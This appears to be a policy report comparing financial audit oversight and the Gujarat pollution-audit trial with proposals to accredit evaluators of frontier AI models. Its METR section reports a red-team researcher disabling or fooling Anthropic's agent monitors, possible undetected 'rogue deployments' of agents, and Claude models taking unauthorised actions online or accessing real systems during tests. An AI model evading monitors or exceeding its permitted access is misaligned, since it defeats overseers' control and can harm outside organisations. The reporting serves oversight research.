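In 1933 the US Senate considered having government auditors check companies' accounts, but the accounting profession wanted companies to hire private auditors. When a senator asked the profession's representative who audited the auditors, he answered, "Our conscience." *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a 2007 speech by a PCAOB board member, recounts the exchange and argues that self-regulation failed.

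Congress accepted the profession's proposal. Within a few years, managers at McKesson & Robbins hid their thefts by overstating the company's inventory and the money customers owed it by about $20 million. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had not checked that the inventory existed. The firm said that managers had told it to skip some checks and that the company's president had decided the scope of the audit. The president turned out to be at the centre of the fraud. An AI auditor is in a similar position if the client decides which version of a model to test and which data to use.

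Scandals in the 1970s led Congress to consider regulating auditors. To avoid regulation, the profession's main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, set up a peer review system in 1977 in which audit firms checked one another's quality controls. A Public Oversight Board of people from outside the profession monitored the system. Like an accredited register, this was a voluntary scheme run by a profession and supervised by outsiders.

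The outsiders overseeing auditors had little power. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the system as it was ending. Audit firms funded the oversight board through dues, and the board's charter capped its budget at $5.2 million. The board lacked full authority over discipline and the rules on auditors' independence. The profession's investigators could not force anyone to hand over records or keep their evidence confidential, which delayed investigations. An expert panel recommended that peer reviewers treat the oversight board as their client, but the profession refused.

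In 25 years, peer review never produced an adverse or even a qualified report on a major firm. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, passed its review after Enron had revealed accounting errors. According to the PCAOB speech, reviewers accepted too readily that the faults they found were isolated. Reviewers also had a reason to be lenient, because their own firms faced peer review. The government's chief accountant for securities had predicted "mutual back scratching" when the system began.

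The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) has stronger powers than the old oversight board, but like that board, it depends on the bodies it oversees for its income. A register of AI auditors could repeat the mistake of peer review if it let auditors judge complaints against colleagues who might later judge complaints against them. The old board told Congress that the public members of its successor would find it hard to control practising auditors, even if the auditors were a minority of the members.

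### What the PCAOB does

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires accounting firms that audit public companies to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audits, investigates misconduct and fines offenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, oversees the PCAOB.

An inspector picks some of a firm's audits and reads the files. Suppose a company's managers valued its warehouses at $50 million, and the auditor accepted the figure after one phone call. The inspector would look in the file for better evidence, such as an independent valuation, and record a deficiency if there was none. The PSA does not assess counsellors' work in this way.

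The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more public companies as clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes its findings on individual audits without waiting for the firm to correct them. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months, according to its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but also hides useful information from companies choosing an auditor.

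The PCAOB also punishes auditors. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

### Britain's registers of auditors

Britain's arrangement looks more like the health-care scheme. Professional bodies, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, register auditors, inspect their work and discipline them. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees these bodies, much as the PSA oversees registers.

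Financial audit oversight differs from accredited voluntary registers in two large ways. First, auditors must be on a register to sign the audits that company law requires, so an expelled auditor must stop doing that work. Second, the FRC itself inspects the most important audits, including those of listed companies, banks and some insurers. Firms that do these audits must join a second register, which the FRC runs. The professional bodies inspect other audits, such as those of private companies, charities and pension schemes.

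| Question | Accredited health registers | British auditors | American auditors of public companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must practitioners register? | No | Yes | Yes, at the level of the firm |
| Who keeps the register? | An independent register | Professional bodies, and the FRC for the most important audits | The PCAOB |
| Does the overseer inspect practitioners' work? | No | Yes, for the most important audits | Yes |
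| Can an expelled practitioner carry on? | Yes | Not with audits required by law | Not with public companies |

Smaller audit firms did much worse in the FRC's own inspections than in those by the professional bodies. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports on 116 audits that its staff inspected in 2025/26, of which 103 were by the six largest firms. At the smaller firms on its register, the FRC found that only 46% of the audits it inspected were good or needed no more than limited improvements. The professional bodies inspected other audits by those firms and rated 92% of them positively.

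The FRC suggests that part of the difference comes from the size and complexity of the audits it inspects. That is plausible, and the 46% is only six of 13 audits, but the professional bodies may also be more lenient. The FRC could find out by reinspecting some of the files those bodies have inspected. An overseer of AI registers would learn more from reinspecting a few audits than from reading a register's inspection policy.

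In March 2026 the FRC announced that it would focus more on whether firms have good systems for managing quality, and would inspect smaller firms less extensively. It says that it is targeting its effort, not reducing it. Its own findings suggest that focusing on systems is risky, because most of the largest firms have improved theirs but this doesn't always lead to consistently good audits. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 carries the same risk because it also assesses management systems.

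### What inspectors find

The latest results vary widely between groups of firms. The American figures compare inspections in 2024 and 2025, and the British ones compare 2024/25 and 2025/26.

| Audits inspected | Faulty the year before | Faulty in the latest year | What counts as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, four largest firms | 20% | 8% | The auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion |
| US, audits of brokerage firms | More than 75% | 66% | The audit had deficiencies under US standards |
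| UK, six largest firms, inspected by the FRC | 14% | 17% | The audit needed more than limited improvements |
| UK, other firms, inspected by the FRC | 62% | 54% | The audit needed more than limited improvements |
| UK, audits inspected by professional bodies | 15% | 8% | The audit was not good or generally acceptable |

An audit can be deficient even when the company's accounts are correct, so a deficiency rate of 8% doesn't mean that 8% of companies published false accounts. In the warehouse example, the managers' figure may have been right even though the auditor had too little evidence for it. The PCAOB (2026) makes this point in its report on Deloitte, where inspectors found serious deficiencies in three of 64 audits. An auditor can also do everything the standards require and still miss a clever fraud.

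Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the results may not represent all of a firm's work. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns against using them to rank firms or to compare one year with another. The centre represents the audit industry, but the warning is reasonable. The FRC tested for this problem by also inspecting some lower-risk audits from the six largest firms, and found no significant difference in quality from the riskier ones.

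The deficiency rate at the four largest American firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, so quickly that some observers doubt the figures. At EY, the number of deficient audits fell from 18 out of 64 to three out of 64 in a single year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. It puts the odds that the overall fall was due to chance at one in 14,000. That calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, so it can't rule out a change in how inspectors chose them. The post suggests that the PCAOB or the SEC may have removed findings after the firms objected, but describes this as speculation. The law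 keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential.

Other figures are consistent with either a real improvement or leniency. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports deficiency rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton in the same round of inspections. The PCAOB was clearly still finding faults, though it could have favoured the most powerful firms. The FRC, which rates audits in Britain independently of the PCAOB, gave each of the Big Four's British firms positive ratings for at least 89% of inspected audits two years running.

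Researchers have studied inspections extensively, but their findings conflict on how much inspections improve audits. The effect is hard to measure in the United States because Sarbanes-Oxley changed many rules at once and the regulator didn't choose at random which auditors to inspect.

### A regulator under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The PCAOB's chair was forced out in July 2025, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9% less than the year before, and its staff is shrinking, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025)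 reports.

The PCAOB has also relaxed its rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to ease the quality control standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In August the PCAOB was also planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

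Some of the changes point towards stronger oversight. In November the PCAOB created five specialist enforcement units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It also wants a permanent inspection programme for audits of brokerage firms by early 2027.

Congress made the PCAOB independent of auditors, but the board still depends on politicians and the SEC. An overseer of AI registers would have the same problem if ministers could replace its leaders or cut its budget whenever AI companies complained. Publishing its findings would help, because outsiders would notice if the number of faults it reported suddenly fell.

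### The Gujarat trial

None of these reforms stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a much bigger change on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

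In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to hire environmental auditors. An auditor visited a plant in three seasons each year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator certified auditors and checked their qualifications every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

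These safeguards were stricter on paper than those of most voluntary registers. But plants told the researchers that they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

The researchers studied 473 plants over two years. They assigned 233 at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one for comparison. The new system had four parts:

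- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

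The researchers also sent engineers to some of the comparison plants to measure false reporting under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, with the same certificates, and they reported more honestly at the plants where they had been assigned at random and paid from the fund. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the changed incentives, not just from better auditors joining the new system.

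The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

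Extreme readings at a few plants affect the size of this result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors.

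The researchers introduced the first three parts of the system together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that it helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the repeat measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no extra work.

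### If the client still chooses and pays

Gujarat's certified auditors show that a register can check qualifications and threaten to expel members while many of them still file false reports. A register of AI auditors that let clients choose and pay their auditors would have the same weakness. It might still remove the worst auditors, but the rest would know that a harsh report could lose them their next contract.

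Repeat tests are the easiest part of financial audit oversight for a voluntary register to copy. The register could require its members' contracts to allow it to redo any audit. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten audits and the register has a 20% chance of repeating each one. The chance that it repeats none of them is about 11%. At 1%, the minimum share of entries that the PSA checks on a health register, that chance rises to about 90%.

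It would be harder for a register to choose the auditor and control the fee. A register could offer to assign a member at random and collect a fixed fee from the client, but a company that wanted a friendly auditor could hire someone outside the scheme. Plants in Gujarat's new system could not do this. A buyer with enough power, such as a government department, could insist on random assignment when it bought AI systems.

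The pollution result also depended on a regulator that punished bad readings. New York's hiring law doesn't require employers to act on a bad impact ratio, so more honest audits there might make the reports more accurate without changing the software.

Assigning a new auditor every year could be wasteful too. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning auditors for several years in such cases. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how to get the best performance from a complicated system.

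### Why AI audits are harder to inspect

A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit file with detailed standards that everyone in the profession knows. AI auditing has no such agreed standards. An inspector could tell whether an AI auditor had invented data or made arithmetic errors, but would often have to use personal judgement to decide whether the test was good enough.

Companies publish accounts every year in much the same form. If an auditor misses a false figure, the company may later correct its accounts or go bankrupt, and investigators can then review the audit file. But AI developers can replace a model within months, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software was biased. A register would therefore have fewer chances to discover AI auditors' past mistakes.

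The Gujarat measurements were easier still to check, because the engineers used the same methods as the auditors at the same chimney or drain. To repeat an AI test, an inspector would need the same model version, data and supporting software. Even then, a more skilful evaluator could get a model to do more, so a different score would not prove that the first evaluator was dishonest. Bias audits of hiring software are better suited to this kind of check, because an inspector can recalculate the ratios from saved records.

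These difficulties may be a reason for governments to do some AI tests themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including audits of public companies and safety checks on aircraft. It found that public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain and companies' claims were expensive to verify. It recommends direct government involvement in safety-critical tests of advanced models, and private auditors under public oversight for most checks of governance and security. The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure which arrangement works best.

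Inspection on the American scale would also be far too expensive for a new AI register. The PCAOB's budget is hundreds of times the £791,000 that the PSA expects to spend on its accredited registers programme. But a small field needs fewer inspections, and the FRC inspects just over a hundred audits a year to cover its part of the British market.

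## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and how could they be accredited?

A frontier AI developer usually decides how much an outside evaluator may see, and sometimes what the evaluator may publish, whereas a company that wants its accounts audited has to show the auditor its financial records. By the end of 2026, four kinds of organisation were evaluating frontier AI models.

| Kind of evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | What the public sees |
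|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit, such as METR | Donors | The developer | Full reports, which the developer may be able to redact |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Usually the developer | Some results and incident reports |
| Specialist testing firm | Usually the developer | The developer | Mostly what the developer chooses to report |
| Consultancy, such as Accenture | The developer | The developer | Not yet settled |

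Accounting firms such as Aprio, which so far has ISO accreditation only for certifying management systems, may eventually join them.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) relies on donors, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also said that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

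One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, a test nobody could have run from outside the company. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

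Public funding makes a government institute more independent, because a developer can't cut off its income. The institute still needs the developer's help to test a model without its usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute ran such a test on Claude Mythos 5 and reported in August 2026 that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

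Developers also use tests built by outside partners. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests from a single partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some of the records.

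### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and question the staff who make decisions about it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than the PCAOB's 2026 budget. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

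Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. It would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with the company. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its requirements for evaluators. For example, they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture could easily survive losing one client, but the team that does this work might find it harder.

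Six METR employees received similar access in October, a month after Anthropic and other companies pledged in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic can't veto what the METR employees publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

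Some critics doubt that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors must follow much stricter rules about personal relationships with clients. Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times, which is some evidence that social ties haven't stopped it from criticising the company.

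### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* on the risks from its own models. The report's case on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited misalignment.

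Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so the review includes no new tests of the models. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators, on less generous terms than those evaluators received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The researchers say Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and did not change their conclusions.

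The best guess of Jurkovic and colleagues was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training, so it is weak reassurance about the next model, which will probably be more capable. They also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

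The public version of the report omitted some examples that led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders know this, but can't check whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

METR had more information for some other reviews. For *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but in return METR could tell readers whether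 it had done so and whether the missing information mattered. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so they don't show whether better access made METR more critical.

METR was also critical in May, when it found the evidence in a report by Anthropic inadequate. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of an earlier model automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. The report relied partly on a small survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

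### What would a credential have added?

An insurer deciding whether to cover a company that runs its business on Claude might be given METR's October review. If the insurer had never heard of METR, it would learn from a register entry that an outside body had checked the reviewers' competence and would hear complaints about them. AI safety researchers already know METR's work, so they would learn very little from the entry.

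A register could also enforce rules on independence. At present METR discloses its social ties and leaves readers to decide whether they matter. A register could require any reviewer with a close friend or former partner on the developer's staff to withdraw, and could investigate anyone who did not.

Evaluators who hold developers' secrets also need good security, which a reader can't inspect. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A nervous developer might share more with an evaluator whose credential required regular security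 checks.

The most useful addition would be an inspector who could read the withheld examples and judge whether they supported METR's view of the monitoring. A PCAOB inspector reviews a financial auditor's files in much the same way. But Anthropic would have to give the inspector access, and a voluntary register can't force it to.

A credential would not have given the three reviewers more to read or removed Anthropic's veto. It could also have misled the insurer, which might see a quality mark and assume that METR had tested the models, when METR had only read a document. The insurer needs to know how thorough this particular review was, which the reviewers' credential would not show.

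### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan so far for checking frontier developers, offers a better way to tell readers how thorough an audit was. It defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information. This demanding definition would exclude tests that anyone could run on a public chatbot, and probably the October review.

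The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because even an unreleased model can cause harm. Auditors would have to state the conditions under which their findings hold. If a developer changed its model or its safeguards, findings that depended on the old version would lapse automatically.

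The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor does | When it could be used |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the developer's information and mainly judges particular systems; this matches the best current practice | Now, as the starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
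| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines systems, processes and risks more fully | After further research |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the developer | After further research |

The October review might not even reach AAL-1, since it was lighter than METR's best work. The insurer would have learned more from a label stating this than from any credential about METR.

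Brundage and colleagues also want governments to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. A government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could punish poor auditors, including by revoking their accreditation. Separately, organisations in the field would create an accreditation programme with tiered certifications, specialty endorsements and ways to hold auditors to account. An evaluator might, for example, start with a basic certificate and an endorsement for biological risks, then move up a tier after working on several audits under supervision.

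Together, these two bodies would look a lot like an accredited register. The field would run the credential, and an official body would oversee the auditors who hold it. The proposal would go further than the British health-care scheme in some ways. Its auditors are commercial and non-profit organisations, whereas health registers cover only individuals. Its overseer could also act against a particular auditor, which the Professional Standards Authority can't do to a counsellor.

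The field could start the accreditation programme without waiting for a new law. Until the oversight body existed, though, the programme would be an ordinary voluntary scheme run by the people it certifies, like the peer reviews that never gave a major American accounting firm a bad report. In the meantime, it would help to follow another of the recommendations, that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent, published analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. Gerchick and colleagues did such an analysis of New York's bias audits and found problems that no credential had prevented.

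To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues call for them to disclose financial ties and for a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Several authors work for organisations that could gain business from the plan, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, though the paper notes that authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

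### A clearinghouse that chooses the evaluator

The problem of payment is central to *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, fund the system through a voluntary fee paid by AI companies, and choose the auditor for each audit.

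The last two jobs resemble the changes that made Gujarat's environmental auditors more honest, so this part of the plan has experimental evidence behind it. But the fee is optional, so a developer that expected a harsh report could decline to pay it and hire its own evaluator.

Assigning evaluators neutrally would also have little effect at first. If only two organisations can test a frontier model for a particular danger, the developer can guess which will be assigned and get to know both. Neutral assignment would work better once there were more competent evaluators, which is one reason the proposal includes funding for new firms.

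Garcia and Siegel Singh worry about political influence. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, making it harder for an agency to do neutral testing of models itself. They propose that Congress instead give the government a role in overseeing private auditors. A federal clearinghouse could still come under the kind of political pressure that has changed the PCAOB's leadership and cut its budget, and it would control the auditors' income as well as their accreditation.

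A simpler approach is to set conditions for each evaluation, as the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, did in its 2025 standard, AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its requirements. Evaluators need at least open-ended access to query a model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

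A register could require its members to state in every report whether the evaluation met AEF-1. It could also forbid them to accept contracts that fell short of it, but they would then have had to turn down some of the work from which the public has learned the most about frontier developers. In the October review, for example, the developer had a veto and the reviewers could not query a model, but readers still benefited from the review.

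### Can a credential keep up?

Accreditation normally lasts three years for a British health register, but the skills that make a good AI evaluator now may be of little use three years later. Developers also change their criteria. Anthropic's August report included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so an evaluator who had learned the previous thresholds would have been out of date.

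Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing the risk that humans will lose control of AI. She says that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and that developers' claims are too vague to verify. If she is right, an accreditation examiner has no accepted answers to mark a candidate's work against.

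In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argued that writing one set of audit standards after another could do harm, because the technology would overtake them. They proposed a permanent board that would keep revising the standards, as similar bodies do in accounting and other industries. Such a board could adopt better methods only after someone had developed them.

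A register can avoid some of the problem by examining how evaluators work instead of which tests they use. Evaluators should keep complete records, report their failed attempts and confirm that a practice network is cut off from the internet before testing a model in it. The partner whose tests connected Claude to real systems broke the last rule, which will still be a good one when today's models are obsolete. But an evaluator could follow every such rule and still be poor at getting a model to show what it can do.

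Cotra would rather have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Publishing evidence has a clear advantage over a credential because it lets readers judge the work itself. METR's May review shows how well this can work, since anyone can understand why a missing answer shouldn't count as a "no".

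Cotra accepts that some details must stay secret, and Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors or has commercial value. Even if METR published all the evidence, the insurer in the earlier example might lack the expertise to assess it. Credentials are therefore most useful where the evidence is secret or the reader isn't an expert. In the October review, they are most useful for the judgement about Anthropic's monitoring.

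### Too few experts, too little access

Very few people can evaluate frontier AI models well, and a register would need some of them to assess applications from the rest. This would leave the examiners less time to test models. They would also be judging their colleagues and competitors, as accountants did before Enron.

Tiers and specialty endorsements would help, since a person could qualify to test for hacking without knowing any biology. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations form consortia when none of them has all the expertise an audit needs. The shortage will change if Anthropic and Accenture spend what they expect to. Anyone following the field in 2026 could learn the reputations of a handful of evaluators. That will be much harder once large consultancies have hired hundreds of newcomers, and buyers will then learn more from a credential.

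Access may matter more than an evaluator's skill or status. The METR researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitors could not have done so with only a certificate and access to a public chatbot. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. But an expert without access can contribute little to the kind of audit Brundage and colleagues describe.

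A credential could still help evaluators get access to models. Developers worried about leaks have less reason to refuse a team whose security and conduct someone else has checked. But those that want to avoid scrutiny will refuse anyway, or choose the most deferential team on the register. Only a customer, insurer or government that has something these developers want could change that.

### Who would be left out?

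Entry requirements tend to favor people who already have the resources to meet them. Adan and colleagues studied who decided what to test in 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access the tests depended on. African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the rest. Some of the projects were led from Africa, but those without control of their own resources achieved at most partial independence.

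Governments showed the same pattern. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, researchers at Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. The published record shows no case of Kenya running a model itself, though it may have been able to.

A register that admitted only evaluators who had run several tests on frontier models would select for access instead of competence. The Kenyan researchers might not qualify, although they could be among the few people able to tell whether a model would help someone defraud a Kiswahili speaker. A Western evaluator with ample computing power would qualify without knowing the language.

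A specialty endorsement for languages or local fraud would test more fairly what the Kenyan researchers can do. A register could also lower its fees for evaluators in poorer countries and count work on test design as experience. These changes would help people join the register, but wouldn't give them computers. Adan and colleagues argue that wider access has to come with control over priorities, methods and publication, which participation alone doesn't provide. Their sample is small and covers only projects with enough documentation to study. But the joint tests suggest that the problem isn't confined to Africa, because most of the other participating institutes came from rich countries and some of them also had little control.

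University researchers face a different risk. Under a voluntary scheme, an unregistered academic could keep testing public models, as ProPublica's journalists could. But Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for good-faith researchers, provided that auditors follow established best practices. If courts or developers treated accreditation as the proof of good practice, an academic without it might face a lawsuit or lose access to a model for work that would be safe for a registered firm. Lawmakers could prevent this by basing the protection on researchers' conduct, whether or not they are registered.

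## What have governments set up for AI auditors so far?

Britain and California are preparing registers of AI auditors, but neither had opened one by December 2026. Illinois has ordered large AI developers to hire outside auditors, and six AI companies have promised the White House to do the same.

### Britain's three options

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance.

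| Option | What someone would approve | Main drawback, in the government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual practitioners | It relies on training and qualifications that the field has yet to develop |
| Certification of processes | A method, such as a way of auditing for bias | It is slow and expensive, and best practice is still changing |
| Accreditation of firms | An assurance firm | Few suitable standards exist |

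The government prioritised credentials for individual professionals, largely because the options for processes and firms need standards that are still missing. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and could make the method harder to update. Firms offer such varied services that it would be hard to cover them all with one set of requirements. Demand for professional credentials was also growing, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals.

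A register of people also needs some idea of what competent work looks like. But a profession can agree on a code of ethics before it agrees on methods, because rules against inventing data or hiding a conflict of interest don't depend on knowing the best way to measure bias.

Registered auditors who follow the code could still do harm by using bad tools. The roadmap cites World Privacy Forum research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm.

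The government also distinguished between certification, which helps people develop expertise in a subject, and registration, which assesses the skills and experience they already have. Registration looks better suited to the current workforce, since firms mostly train their own auditors. The roadmap suggested that certification could start with auditing, which the government considered more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

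### The BCS consortium

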